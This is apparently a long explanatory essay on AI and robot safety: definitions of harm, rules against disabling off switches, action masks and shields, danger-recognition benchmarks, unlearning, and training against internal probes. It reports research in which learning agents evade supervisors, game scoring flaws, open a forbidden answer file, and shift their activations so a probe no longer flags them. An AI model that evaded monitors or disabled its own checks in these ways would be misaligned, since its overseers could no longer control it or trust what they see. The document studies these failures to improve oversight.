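Suppose a hospital delivery robot passes a patient lying on the floor and continues its round. If continuing the round is the default action, Richens and colleagues' formula gives a harm of zero, because a default action is never worse than itself. The definition with a default utility can count this as harm or not, depending on the default chosen. In Beckers and colleagues' example, a diner who leaves no tip harms the waiter in the United States, where waiters depend on tips, but only fails to benefit the waiter in much of Europe. Similarly, the robot harms the patient if the hospital has led patients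 to expect its robots to call a nurse. Beckers and colleagues regard this flexibility as a strength, and it does help people see what they disagree about, but a robot's designers have to choose the default in advance.

A different problem arises when the victims would have been harmed anyway. Beckers and colleagues describe a military drone that mistakes a refugee camp for a rebel camp and bombs it, just before the rebels would have killed all the refugees. Comparing outcomes with and without the bombing shows no harm, because the refugees die either way. The causal definition can hold fixed the fact that the rebels did not kill them. The refugees would then have lived without the bombing, so the drone caused their deaths. A more elaborate version of the formula from Richens and colleagues can also give this answer, but Beckers and colleagues object that it lets the modeller choose which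 causal paths to count.

In another example from Beckers and colleagues, a driverless car is eight seconds from colliding with a stationary car. It steers into the safety fence, which injures its passenger, Bob. Suppose no injury is worth 1, the injury from the fence 0.5 and the collision 0. The car has harmed Bob because he is worse off than he could expect. But if its only alternative was to carry on, it did not cause what they call strict harm, because the collision would have been worse. A ban on harm would therefore forbid both options, while a ban on strict harm would permit steering into the fence.

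Bob, however, says that if the car had alerted him, he could have steered around the obstacle. If that option is added to the model, the same act counts as strict harm. The verdict therefore depends on which alternatives the designers list, and on whether Bob really could have avoided the obstacle.

Small risks to many people raise the question of how to add harms up. In Beckers and colleagues' example, a driverless car has a one-in-a-million chance of a fatal crash per trip at the speed limit, and half that chance at 80 per cent of the limit. A quick arrival is worth 1, a slower one 0.9 and death −1,000,000. Driving at the limit causes only the crashes that slower driving would have prevented, so its expected harm is about 1,000,000 × 1/2,000,000 = 0.5, compared with 0.1 for the delay. Yet most people prefer the faster car. Beckers and colleagues can reproduce this preference by treating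 very small probabilities as zero.

That is a poor rule for a manufacturer, though it may describe how passengers choose, because over ten million trips the faster setting would kill about five more people. Probabilities alone also don't determine the right weights, since people accept a one-in-a-million risk when they drive to a pharmacy but are alarmed by the same risk from a gas leak. A simple total also ignores who bears the risk, so Beckers and colleagues suggest a penalty for policies that harm an identifiable group much more than the average. A factory might need such a penalty if one night cleaner faced nearly all the danger from its robots.

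### Three definitions of disabling an off switch

A stop signal is simpler to define than interference with it. Designers could forbid a software agent from touching one device, from weakening its operators' power to stop it, or from weakening that power through other people and agents.

| What the rule protects | Interference it still allows | Legitimate work it blocks |
|---|---|---|
| One device, the shutdown script | Changing the clock; running a copy on another machine | Fixing a bug in the script |
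| The operators' power to stop the agent | Talking an operator out of a shutdown; asking another agent to prevent it | Also moving a job to a second machine, changing an expired password or restarting the network |
| That power and its use, including through other people and agents | Little, if someone can apply the rule correctly | Also warning that a shutdown would damage a database, or handing part of a job to another agent |

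Wider rules can require much more review time. For example, an agent might issue 1,000 commands and messages a day, of which one touches the script, 40 others affect machines, passwords or networks, and 150 more go to people or other agents. If a person spends five minutes approving each restricted action, approvals take five minutes a day under the narrowest rule, about three and a half hours under the middle one, and about 16 hours under the widest.

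The middle rule also needs a measure of the power to stop the agent. This could be the probability p that a stop command sent now would halt everything the agent is running within a minute. If the rule lets each action lower p by up to 0.001, a thousand permitted actions could reduce it from 1 to 0. A fixed minimum, such as p ≥ 0.99, prevents this. But if a network fault lowers p to 0.98, the agent breaks the rule without having done anything, and a ban on all further actions would keep it from repairing the fault. Counting only the changes the agent causes avoids this problem, but again requires knowing what would have happened otherwise.

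Someone also has to estimate p. The same password-change command has no effect on p if the operators receive the new password, but could reduce it to zero if they don't.

Persuasion is even harder to define. An agent might write, "Stopping now will leave the customer database half converted." The operators need to know this if it is true, but the message is part of the interference if it is false or if the agent started the conversion to make a shutdown damaging. A ban on all messages about shutdown is easy to enforce but would keep true warnings from the operators. A more workable rule would have the agent fill in a fixed form, stating which jobs are running and how long a safe stop would take, and have a separate program check the answers against logs. The form leaves little room for persuasion, though the agent can report only the kinds of loss that the form's designers thought of. Designers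 could also let the agent delegate only to agents that the same switch stops, which a program can check without judging motives.

### What a rule for a robot arm can get wrong

Temporal logic removes the ambiguity of English from a rule. Weld and Etzioni considered using it to make an agent prove each action harmless, but decided that the computation would be intractable. A rule about a few specific conditions is much easier to check. For a robot arm that sometimes holds a blade, designers might write

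G((near ∧ sharp) → X still)

Here *near* means that a person is within 1.1 m, *sharp* means that the gripper holds something that can cut, and *still* means that the arm has stopped. The rule requires that whenever *near* and *sharp* are both true, *still* is true at the next step. If each step lasts 0.5 s, an arm that needs 0.4 s to react and stop can comply.

The formula is exact, but the three words in it depend on sensors and on labels that people chose:

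- *Near* can be false when it should be true. A camera may miss someone kneeling behind a pallet, or measure the distance to a worker's chest when the worker's hand is much closer. It can also be true when it should be false, for example because of a jacket on a hook.
- *Sharp* may cover knives but not the edge of a cracked plastic housing. A knife in a sheath may count as sharp although it can't cut anyone.
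- *Still* describes the joints. The arm can be still while a part slides out of its gripper, or while it presses someone's hand against the bench, when the safe response would be to move away.
- The timing has gaps. A person who crosses the 1.1 m line just after a reading can walk another 0.8 m before the next one.

A narrower rule also depends on more labels. If the system detects people correctly 98 per cent of the time and sharp objects 95 per cent of the time, with independent errors, it applies the rule in only 0.98 × 0.95 ≈ 93 per cent of the cases that need it. Dropping *sharp* from the rule would raise this to 98 per cent, but the arm would then have to stop near people whatever it was holding, even when handing over a blunt part. Engineers can therefore make the rule more reliable by broadening it, but the arm will do less useful work.

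### Testing whether models recognise danger

Much of what people mean by harm is never written as a formula. Sermanet and colleagues give the examples of putting a soft toy on a hot stove and serving peanuts to someone with an allergy. They released the first ASIMOV benchmark, from Google DeepMind, to test whether AI models recognise such dangers. It pairs scenes and situations with instructions, and a model has to decide whether each instruction is undesirable. The answer often depends on the situation. Picking up a chainsaw to cut a table leg may be right for a demolition robot but not for a robot butler clearing the dinner table.

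The researchers also gave models written rules of behaviour, called constitutions. An AI system drafted many of these rules from images of dangerous scenes and hospital injury reports. It could also amend them after considering difficult cases, which raised one constitution's agreement with human judgements from 68.7 to 80.6 per cent. The best result with a generated constitution was 84.3 per cent, higher than with human-written rules or no rules, though the model still disagreed with people on nearly one instruction in six.

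*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) introduced a second version with harder tests. In 319 written scenarios, the three leading models of September 2025 identified the most likely injury with an average accuracy of 92.3 per cent. They were much worse at predicting what an action would do, which matters more for a block because it has to judge actions. The best score was 74 per cent for predicting whether an action would raise or lower the risk, and 66 per cent for predicting how severe any injury would be after the action.

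The models also did worse with video than with text, by 27 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.1 and 40 for GPT-5. Gemini 2.5 Pro's estimates of the last moment a robot could have prevented an injury were off by about 0.75 s on average, long enough for a person to walk 1.2 m at normal speed.

In another test, each model was given a picture and a robot's physical limits, then asked to point to objects the robot could handle safely. The limits included things such as a maximum load of 20 kg, or a simple clamp that an unbalanced object would twist out of. The models broke the limits in 38.6 to 75 per cent of cases. Extra reasoning time reduced the errors, and models that the team trained on such problems did better than all the leading models.

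People set the correct answers, and the team removed text scenarios on which its five raters disagreed too much. This is sensible for a benchmark, because questions need agreed answers to be marked, but it also removes the cases where harm is hardest to define. Even a perfect score would not cover those cases.

Newer models are probably better at these tests. In July 2026, Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* reported significant gains in following safety instructions and detecting people nearby. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) introduced ASIMOV-Agentic, which tests whether a robot's reasoning model refuses unsafe requests to its tools and asks a person for help when it is uncertain. In November, Google DeepMind released ASIMOV-Jailbreak, which tests whether robots resist prompts designed to bypass their safeguards. According to EconoTimes'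 *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026), the company reported 99.5 per cent resistance for its Gemini 4 Argon model.

A test with physical robots gave a much less reassuring result. For RoboHarm, published in September 2026, the group Robocurve repeatedly ordered GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and a robot policy called MolmoAct2 to carry out five hazardous tasks with two-armed robots. *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the models explicitly refused in only 22 of 300 trials, and 20 of those came from one model on one task. RoboHarm and ASIMOV-Jailbreak tested different models, so the two figures don't contradict each other. But a model that can label an instruction as dangerous in a written test may still carry it out when it controls a robot arm.

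### Measurements and learned judges

Some philosophers would give up on defining harm. One of them, Bradley, quoted by Beckers and colleagues, calls the notion a "Frankensteinian jumble" and wants to replace it with better-defined ones. Machine-safety engineers already do something similar by setting limits on a robot arm's force, speed and distance from people. Physical limits suit burns, crushing and collisions because the damage depends mainly on physical quantities. One part of the off-switch problem can be handled the same way, since a test can measure whether a machine halts within a minute of a stop command. People still have to decide how hard a blow is acceptable, but they can do so once, in public, before anyone switches on the robot.

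Advocates of formal rules want to extend this approach as far as possible. Their best argument is that people can inspect a written rule and find its errors. Those who prefer learned judges answer that no list of measurements will cover the peanut or the chainsaw, or separate an honest warning from manipulation. They are right about these cases, because a model that has learned from many examples can apply a concept to situations nobody listed.

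But with a learned judge, people still have to choose and label examples of the forbidden action and decide what to do when the labels conflict. Errors in the judge are harder to find than gaps in a written rule because people can't read the judge's criteria. A capable policy that searches for the nearest unblocked strategy may also find actions that the judge wrongly approves. A written constitution restores some clarity because people can read and amend it, but the model still has to interpret every word. Sermanet and colleagues found that long, specific constitutions held up better than short ones when the underlying model was compromised, because short rules depend more on the model already being well aligned.

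Designers can limit the damage from a judge's errors by letting it add restrictions but never remove any. The judge could then stop an arm from offering a knife blade-first at a permitted speed, but could not raise the speed limit, even if it detected no danger to a worker. If it missed a danger, the limits on force and distance would still apply. Google DeepMind's description of its robots supports keeping these limits separate from the judge. Its models are designed to stop when a person enters their working area, but *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* warns that this is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system".

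Neither measurements nor a judge can settle who has the authority to set the rules. Sermanet and colleagues decline to recommend a universal constitution because laws, cultures and workplaces differ. *ARC* (2026), which proposes a system for governing robots after deployment, similarly argues that ASIMOV-Agentic is necessary but does not determine what a particular robot may do at a particular site. For example, the same robot may be expected to carry knives past staff in a restaurant but forbidden to pick one up in a nursery.

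## Does a block change the policy or only its output?

A well-defined block may stop an action without changing the policy's tendency to attempt it. Training with the block in place may remove that tendency, leave it dormant until the block fails, or lead the policy to reach the same result another way. How much this matters depends on whether the policy is still learning and whether anyone might remove the block.

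### What a mask leaves in place

A policy network usually gives each action a score z and turns the scores into probabilities:

π(a | s) = exp(z_a) / Σ exp(z_b)

An action mask leaves forbidden actions out of the sum used to turn the policy's scores into probabilities. Huang and Ontañón (2020) show in *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* that the training signal for a masked action's score is then zero, so training doesn't directly change that score.

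The corridor robot in cell 3 gives probabilities of 0.7 to moving forward, 0.2 to holding and 0.1 to moving back. Suppose a mask blocks the forward move and the robot trains until it holds 99 per cent of the time. In the simplest case, where each cell has its own scores, training raises the score for holding, lowers the score for moving back by the same amount and leaves the forward score alone. If someone then removed the mask, the robot would move forward 33 per cent of the time. Anyone reading the training logs would have had no warning of this, because the logs would contain no forward moves.

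Real networks share weights between situations, so a masked action's score can drift up or down. Huang and Ontañón trained agents to gather resources in a simple strategy game, using a mask that ruled out many invalid commands. The agents earned the full 40 points on every map with the mask, but when the researchers removed it, they earned 33.5 on the smallest map and 17.4 on the largest. On the largest map, the agents gave a command to an invalid unit about 150 times in a game of at most 200 steps.

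Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms*, found a much larger drop in performance when they removed the mask in Craftax, a survival game with 43 actions. Their best standard masked agent scored 45.6 with its mask and −0.9 without it. An agent of the same design that had never had a mask scored 43.9, so the game did not require one. The masked agent had never needed to learn when an action was allowed, and its activations barely distinguished situations where an action was valid from those where it wasn't. Huang and Ontañón's agents may have kept more of their skill because their mask covered only two of the eight parts of each command, which left them other invalid choices to learn about.

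To fix the agent's dependence on the mask, Zabounidis and colleagues also trained the network to predict which actions the mask would allow. With these predictions in place of the real mask, the agent scored 43.2. But the predictions still work as a mask, so the result doesn't show that the agent stopped preferring invalid actions. Most of the masked actions were useless, such as opening a door where there is none, rather than harmful. The collapse without the mask is therefore better evidence of lost competence than of a dangerous tendency that the mask had been suppressing.

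Training without a mask can have the opposite fault, teaching a policy to avoid an action even where it is valid. In Craftax, the command to go down a staircase is invalid almost everywhere, and agents trained without a mask learned to avoid it. Its probability at staircases fell from about 2.3 per cent to below 0.01 per cent, and stayed under 1 per cent for more than 100 million frames of play. A software agent that learned to avoid unauthorised shutdowns of other teams' machines could similarly become less likely to carry out authorised ones.

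Melcer, Amato and Tripakis (2025) describe a way to change the masked scores themselves in *Learned Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. Their shield learns while the policy does, so it can suddenly forbid an action that the policy strongly favours. They saw favoured actions become about 10²⁰⁰ times as likely as the next best, and forbidding one of these caused huge updates that destabilised training. So they limit the gap between scores and add a training term that pulls each forbidden action's score towards that of the least likely permitted action. If this worked perfectly in the corridor, the robot would move forward only about 1 per cent of the time without its mask, instead of 33 per cent. But Melcer and colleagues designed the term to keep training stable, not to make a shield safe to remove.

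### Who gets the credit for a replaced action

A post-shield, which replaces unsafe choices after the policy has made them, can lead the learner to credit a reward to the wrong action. Suppose that in cell 3 holding is worth 3 and moving back is worth 2, and that the shield turns every forward command into a hold. If the learner credits the reward to the action it chose, it records a value of 3 for moving forward. This equals the value of holding, so training does not discourage the forward command.

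The first of two common repairs is to credit the action that the shield carried out, as *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* recommends. Holding then gets its correct value of 3, but the forward command gets no feedback. If a simple Q-learning robot had learned to value the forward command at 5 before the shield was added, it would keep proposing that command indefinitely.

The other repair is to charge the policy for each correction. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, subtract a penalty that grows with the size of the correction:

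r′ = r − α‖u − u′‖²

Here u is the command the policy proposed, u′ is the command the filter allowed, and α sets the weight of the penalty. With α = 1 and a filter that allows a robot only 0.2 m/s, proposing 0.8 m/s incurs a penalty of 0.36, while proposing 0.3 m/s incurs only 0.01. The best policy under this rule never proposes a command that the filter would correct. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues caution that training may not find that policy, and that the result depends on α.

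Krasowski and colleagues compared these options when they tested masking, replacement and projection. Among other things, they measured the intervention rate, the share of steps on which the safety check changed the policy's action. The table shows the average rates after training for a simulated quadrotor with a fixed set of actions. The policy was trained with PPO, a widely used algorithm that adjusts a policy directly.

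| Safety method | Credit the policy's choice | Same, with a penalty | Credit the executed action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement with a random safe action | 2% | 0% | 82% |
| Replacement with a fixed fallback | 41% | 1% | not tested |
| Projection to the nearest safe action | 46% | 2% | 74% |

The penalty nearly eliminated forbidden proposals. Crediting the executed action made them much more frequent, which Krasowski and colleagues attribute to PPO's assumption that the current policy chose the actions used for training. A form of Q-learning without this assumption had intervention rates of 0 to 1 per cent with the same method of credit. The advice in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* therefore suits only some algorithms.

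The table omits masking because a masked policy cannot propose a forbidden action. Krasowski and colleagues instead measured the size of the policy's set of safe actions, which does not show what the policy would have done without the mask. A post-shield records attempted forbidden actions, which makes it more useful for checking whether a tendency has gone.

Shields also have good results when the same filter is used in training and deployment. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* explains that a fixed shield and its surroundings together form an ordinary learning environment, so algorithms that normally converge still do. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that a policy can train without knowledge of the filter and still reach, in the limit, the performance it would have reached by taking the safety rules into account. *Turning Safety into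 Competence* (2026) describes robot policies that learn to "cooperate with the filter" by choosing strategies that avoid unnecessary overrides. All three results apply to the policy and filter together, and none implies that the policy would be safe without the filter.

### A mask that supplies its own evidence

Liu (2026), in *Auditability Is Not One Property*, tested a mask whose rules came from the agent's own past choices. The task was CartPole, in which an agent pushes a cart left or right to balance a pole and can score up to 500. A program divided situations into 256 types. If the agent had chosen one action at least eight times in a type of situation, and in at least 70 per cent of its visits, that action became a rule and the mask then removed the alternative. The program updated the rules every 50 episodes.

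Across eight runs, the mask left the agent only one action on 36.7 to 74.4 per cent of training steps, and the agent learned nothing from its actions on those steps. The training method changes the policy in proportion to the gradient of log π(a | s). When only one action is available, π(a | s) is always 1 and its logarithm is always 0, so the gradient is also 0.

The mask also added to the evidence for its own rules. Suppose an agent pushes left on 8 of its first 10 visits to a type of situation. The rule "push left" takes effect, and the mask forces a left push on the next 90 visits. The record now contains 98 left pushes out of 100, so the rule looks far better established, although the agent made none of the last 90 choices. In Liu's runs, the mask had produced 68 per cent of the observations behind the final rules, and the program never withdrew a rule.

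Liu then ran the saved policies again without the rules. Their average score fell from 271.6 to 225.1, while agents trained with no mask averaged 327.0. Individual runs varied widely, with one policy's score falling from 500 to 217.9 and another's rising from 96.1 to 486.4 because the rules had been overriding good decisions. With only eight runs, the averages are weak evidence about how much harm such masks do. The loss of training signal is certain because it follows from the arithmetic.

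These were not safety rules, so we can infer little from the scores about a well-built shield. But the feedback loop matters to anyone who updates a shield from experience. If a shield wrongly forbids a harmless action, its logs will never include a case where the action turned out well, so they can't be used to correct the mistake.

### Learning to get round a block

A policy that keeps learning may learn to get around the block, depending on its learning algorithm. Earlier work on safe interruptions showed that a Q-learning agent can ignore interruptions, while an ordinary Sarsa agent learns to avoid them. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) extended this to any block that changes a policy's actions, including one that inspects the policy.

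In the main experiment, an agent chooses whether to do a task in simulation or in reality. In either place, it can complete the task properly or exploit a flaw in the scoring. Proper work earns 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, while exploiting the flaw earns 1 in simulation and 3 in reality. If the agent chooses reality, a supervisor first checks what its policy would do in simulation. If the policy would exploit the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent gets −3. An honest agent would choose reality and earn 2.

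| Algorithm | Where it goes | In simulation | In reality | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit, and the supervisor aborts | −3 |
| Sarsa, learning from executed actions | Simulation | Exploits | Would try to exploit | 1 |
| Evolution strategies | Reality | Completes properly | Exploits | 3 |

Each algorithm behaved the same way in all 100 of its training runs. (The rewards exclude the 10 per cent of episodes in which the experiment sent the agent to the other place.) The block did not remove any algorithm's tendency to exploit the flaw. Q-learning kept trying to exploit it and failing. Sarsa moved to the place with no supervisor. Evolution strategies, which search for the policy with the highest total reward, produced one that behaved well only where the supervisor looked.

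Langlois and Everitt call the Q-learning agent arguably preferable, although it earns the least reward, because its failed attempts make the flaw in the scoring obvious. This complicates the case for penalising corrections. A low intervention rate may mean that the policy has stopped pursuing the forbidden result, or that it has found a version the check doesn't detect. The second explanation is unlikely for the quadrotor, whose check was calculated from known equations of motion, but more plausible for a learned filter. Langlois and Everitt cite *Trial without Error*, by Saunders and colleagues, in which an agent learned to produce inputs that defeated a learned action filter. The same danger arises when training rewards a policy for a low score on a probe.

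The experiment is tiny, with three situations and a few actions, and it didn't include the policy-gradient methods that developers commonly use for language models. But it shows that a competent learner doesn't have to treat a block as part of its environment, and that the choice of algorithm can determine whether it does.

### Networks that compensate for a missing part

Engineers who edit a network hope to remove the harmful tendency or the knowledge behind it, but the rest of the network may compensate for the missing part, even without further training. Suppose one component normally adds 4 to the score of some output and a later component adds 1, for a total of 5. The later component takes the first one's output as part of its input, so when the first is removed, the later one may add 3 instead of 1. The total then falls by 2, half the expected drop of 4.

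In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that when they disabled one of a language model's attention layers, which move information between words, another layer compensated. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found similar compensation for single attention heads in several families of models, though it was usually incomplete and varied greatly between prompts. One cause is that networks rescale their activations to a standard size, so removing one contribution enlarges the others.

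A component may look unimportant because other components compensate when it is removed. An edit that blocks a behaviour on test prompts may also fail on prompts where the compensation is stronger. Both problems can arise even in a policy that has stopped learning, because the compensation happens while the network processes a single input.

### How much retraining restores what was removed

Further training gives a network more ways to recover. In *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) pruned the neurons most closely tied to a concept and then retrained the models, which quickly regained their performance. The concept reappeared partly in earlier layers and partly in neurons that already responded to related meanings, so checking that the original neurons were still missing would not have revealed its return.

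Unlearning methods try to remove knowledge by training instead of by cutting. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) retrained models on some of the removed facts and then asked about others. The models recovered 88 per cent of their original accuracy. The retraining had not supplied those answers, so most of the knowledge must still have been in the weights. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, found that 16 steps of retraining could undo leading unlearning methods.

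Some methods try to make weights resist such tampering. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) trained models against simulated attacks and reported in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* that the safeguards survived hundreds of retraining steps. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) then showed in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* that small changes to the test could make such safeguards fail. Surviving many steps of the tested attacks therefore doesn't guarantee that a safeguard will withstand others.

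The most durable results come from models that never acquired the knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered text about biological threats out of the training data for models with 6.9 billion weights. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens of such text, more than ten times what earlier safeguards had withstood. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues' successor to gradient routing confines a subject to a removable part of the network. Relearning the subject took seven times as many steps with this method as with a standard unlearning method. These figures come from different models and attacks, so they aren't on a single scale, but the gap between 16 steps and 10,000 is too wide for those differences to explain.

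In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) suppressed an ability in one network, then trained a fresh network to imitate its outputs. Restoring the ability through retraining was much harder in the copy than in the original. Their explanation is that unlearning changed the original's outputs but left much of the ability in its weights, and the copy learned only from those outputs.

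O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use dangerous information when it appeared in the prompt, so a model with a search tool may not need to remember it. Filtering and deletion also don't prevent the misuse of skills that an agent needs for its job, such as editing files and stopping programs.

### Who can accept a dormant tendency

When a policy is fixed and the block is permanent, a dormant tendency mainly reduces efficiency. The corridor shield's proof holds for any policy, so the robot's safety doesn't depend on its preferences. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may come to depend on its filter and perform poorly without it, but they accept this because they assume the filter will stay in place.

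The argument depends on that assumption. Suppose the corridor shield fails on one visit to cell 3 in 10,000, and the robot makes 1,000 visits a day. If the unshielded robot would move forward on 33 per cent of visits, it will drive onto the ramp about once a month. If training had also cut that tendency to 1 per cent, this would happen about once in three years. A fail-closed shield would avoid the problem even if the tendency remained.

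The shield's proof still holds while the policy is learning, but only for the rule and the model of the world that its designers wrote down. Langlois and Everitt's results apply most directly here, because training can lead a blocked policy to search for actions the rule doesn't cover. Designers can reduce this danger by freezing the policy before use or by choosing a training algorithm that doesn't adapt to the block. They can also log attempted violations and investigate a sudden fall in their number as carefully as a rise.

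If someone might remove the block, the relevant evidence comes from the tests without masks and the retraining experiments, and most of it is discouraging. A company with no harmful intent might move a policy to a robot that has no shield, switch off a filter that causes too many delays, or retrain an edited model for a new task. Once a developer has published a model's weights, anyone can retrain the model or run it without external checks.

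Critics of shields worry most about agents that could remove the block themselves. Nothing the corridor robot can do in cell 3 affects its shield, so its tendency to go forward is harmless while the shield works. A software agent's forbidden actions, however, may include editing the program that checks its commands. If the policy still has a tendency to do so, a single gap in the rule is enough for the agent to disable the check. The agent can then act on every other tendency the check was holding back.

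## Do probes survive training against them?

A probe that detects an agent's violations also gives its developers a training signal that takes little compute to produce. They could penalise high probe scores until the probe stops flagging violations, but this could happen either because the agent no longer attempts forbidden actions or because the probe no longer detects them.

Discussions of whether probes are robust often mix up three kinds of pressure:

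- Developers train the model on the probe's score, so training rewards anything that lowers it.
- Developers train the model on something else, such as coding, while the probe only watches. The activations may drift, but nothing rewards them for drifting out of the probe's sight.
- An outside attacker leaves the model's weights alone and looks for an input that gets past the probe.

### Two ways to lower a score

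Suppose a probe gives harmful answers a score z of about +2 and harmless ones about −2, and flags scores above 0. Developers then train the model with a penalty of max(0, 1 + z), which is about 3 for a harmful answer and 0 for a harmless one. Training can remove the penalty by making the model write harmless answers. It can also remove it by shifting all the activations so that every score drops by 3. Harmful answers then score about −1 and harmless ones about −5, so neither is penalized, but the text is as harmful as before. The two groups are still 4 apart, so a new probe with its threshold at −3 would separate them.

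Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, find both routes in the gradient that training follows. In simplified form, if τ is an answer written by the policy π, then

∇E[z] = E[z(τ) ∇log π(τ)] + E[∇z(τ)]

When a policy is trained to lower its expected probe score, the gradient has two terms. The first makes high-scoring answers less likely, and the second lowers an answer's score without changing its text. Developers who use the score as a reward in reinforcement learning treat it as a fixed number, which drops the second term. Training then no longer directly pushes the activations to evade the probe, although they can still drift as the weights change.

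Earlier studies found that models trained against a detector can learn to evade it. The newer experiments test when this happens and whether another probe can still detect what the first one misses.

### Frozen and refitted probes

In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, Libon and colleagues (2026) used probes as the only signal for making models safer. They started with Mistral 7B, which has no built-in safeguard, and a copy of Llama 3 8B with its refusal direction removed. Both models comply with harmful requests. They fitted the probes on 750 harmful and 750 harmless answers. At each of 50 training steps, the model wrote new answers and the probe scored every token. Training then reduced the penalty described above, plus a second term that kept the model's ordinary answers close to those of the original model.

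In runs with a frozen probe, its penalty fell to zero, but the models' answers still scored above 0.40 on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1. The probe's scores for harmful and harmless answers had dropped together until even the harmful ones were below the alarm threshold.

In other runs, the researchers refitted the probe to the model's current activations after every step. The probe's direction turned by up to about 90 degrees during training, and harmfulness fell much further. Fresh linear probes fitted to the trained models had an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.90, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 before training. Fresh probes did about as well on the models that had evaded a frozen probe, so evading it had not removed the information from the activations.

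A probe penalises certain activations but doesn't specify what a good answer looks like. At most 1 per cent of the safer models' answers were explicit refusals. One model, asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, gave a recipe for chicken fajitas, which it called a "bomb dish". Other answers were scripts with the harmful part missing, or broke down into empty or repetitive text, such as one that counted from 1 to 61. Broken text like this made up a large share of Mistral's answers. It scores as a success on a harmfulness scale, but a software agent that responded to a penalty with garbled commands could still do damage.

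The method worked better for honesty. On a test of whether a model under pressure contradicts what it says when asked plainly, Qwen3-14B's honesty score rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with one linear probe and to 0.75 with several. Its answers stayed coherent, and new probes still detected dishonesty with an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99.

### Using features as rewards

In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) trained Gemma 3 12B to make fewer false claims. Two probes find factual claims in the model's answers and estimate which are false. The model must then stand by, retract or correct each suspect claim, and another probe scores the retraction or correction. The reward is this score multiplied by ratings for legibility and relevance. The scoring probe reads the activations of a frozen copy of the original model as the copy processes the text. Because training can't alter the copy,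 training can raise the score only by changing what the model writes.

The complete system, which picked the best of 32 attempts at each correction, made 58 per cent fewer false claims than the original model. Only 10 percentage points of this reduction came from the model making fewer errors in the first place, while 13 came from the corrections themselves and 35 from leaving them in the text, which made the rest of the answer more accurate. The number of claims per answer barely changed, so the model had not simply become vaguer. The probes cost about $3,800 to run over the first 300 training steps, compared with an estimated $344,000 for a large model with web search.

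After training, the scoring probes worked as well as before on the trained model's activations. Prasad and colleagues conclude that learning the desired behaviour was easier than evading the probe, but warn that this could change with more training. The same AI grader labelled the probes' training data and judged the final results, so the results would not reveal any consistent mistakes it makes.

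### An agent that opens a forbidden file

In one experiment by Fel and colleagues, an agent has to combine given numbers to reach a target, and its prompt states a range that contains the target. A second file holds the exact answer, but the agent is forbidden to open it. The reward depends only on reaching the target in few attempts, so opening the file can increase the reward. The agent doesn't need the file, however, because the target is always the lowest number in the range.

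Within ten updates of ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent went from opening the file in about 15 per cent of attempts to opening it in 100 per cent. When the researchers subtracted a probe's score from the reward, the agent almost stopped opening the file and learned to solve 96 to 98 per cent of the problems honestly. Replacing the probe with a random direction did not have this effect. The improvement carried over to a task the agents had not trained on, chess puzzles with a forbidden answer file. The original model opened that file in 30 per cent of puzzles, the conventionally trained agent in 99 per cent, and the agents trained with internal scores in at most 0.4 per cent.

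The original probe at first told forbidden from permitted file access with 98 per cent accuracy, where guessing gives 50 per cent. Its accuracy fell to 57 per cent when gradients could pass through its score, and to between 87 and 90 per cent when they couldn't. Even the smaller drop raised its error rate at least fivefold. A newly trained linear probe reached 97 to 98 per cent in every case.

Fel and colleagues also repeated the harmlessness experiment on the two models that Libon and colleagues used. The table gives results for Mistral first, then Llama. The harmless requests all sound dangerous, such as one asking how to kill a computer process.

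| Training | Harmfulness score | Harmless requests answered | Original probe's AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 / 0.71 | 98% / 98% | 0.87 / 0.87 |
| Gradient passes through a refitted probe | 0.16 / 0.19 | 98% / 90% | 0.64 / 0.52 |
| Reward from a frozen copy | 0.01 / 0.01 | 80% / 86% | 0.84 / 0.85 |

The reward from a frozen copy made the models much less harmful and left the original probe nearly intact, but the models refused more often. Because the two methods differ in several ways, the researchers also tested the effect of the gradient separately. Adding a penalty with a gradient that passed through the original probe lowered the probe's AUROC by 0.15 on Mistral, to 0.67, and by 0.10 on Llama, to 0.74. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so these drops show that training made the probe worse at ranking answers, beyond any uniform drop in scores.

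After 400 updates with gradients through the probe, Mistral's original probe had an AUROC of 0.30, so it usually ranked harmful answers below harmless ones. New linear probes still scored 0.83 to 0.87. With the frozen copy, longer training instead led the models to write long moralising passages or repeated refusals that earned a good score. Each harmlessness setting had only one training run, so the exact figures could change if the runs were repeated.

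### What a model expresses and what it relies on

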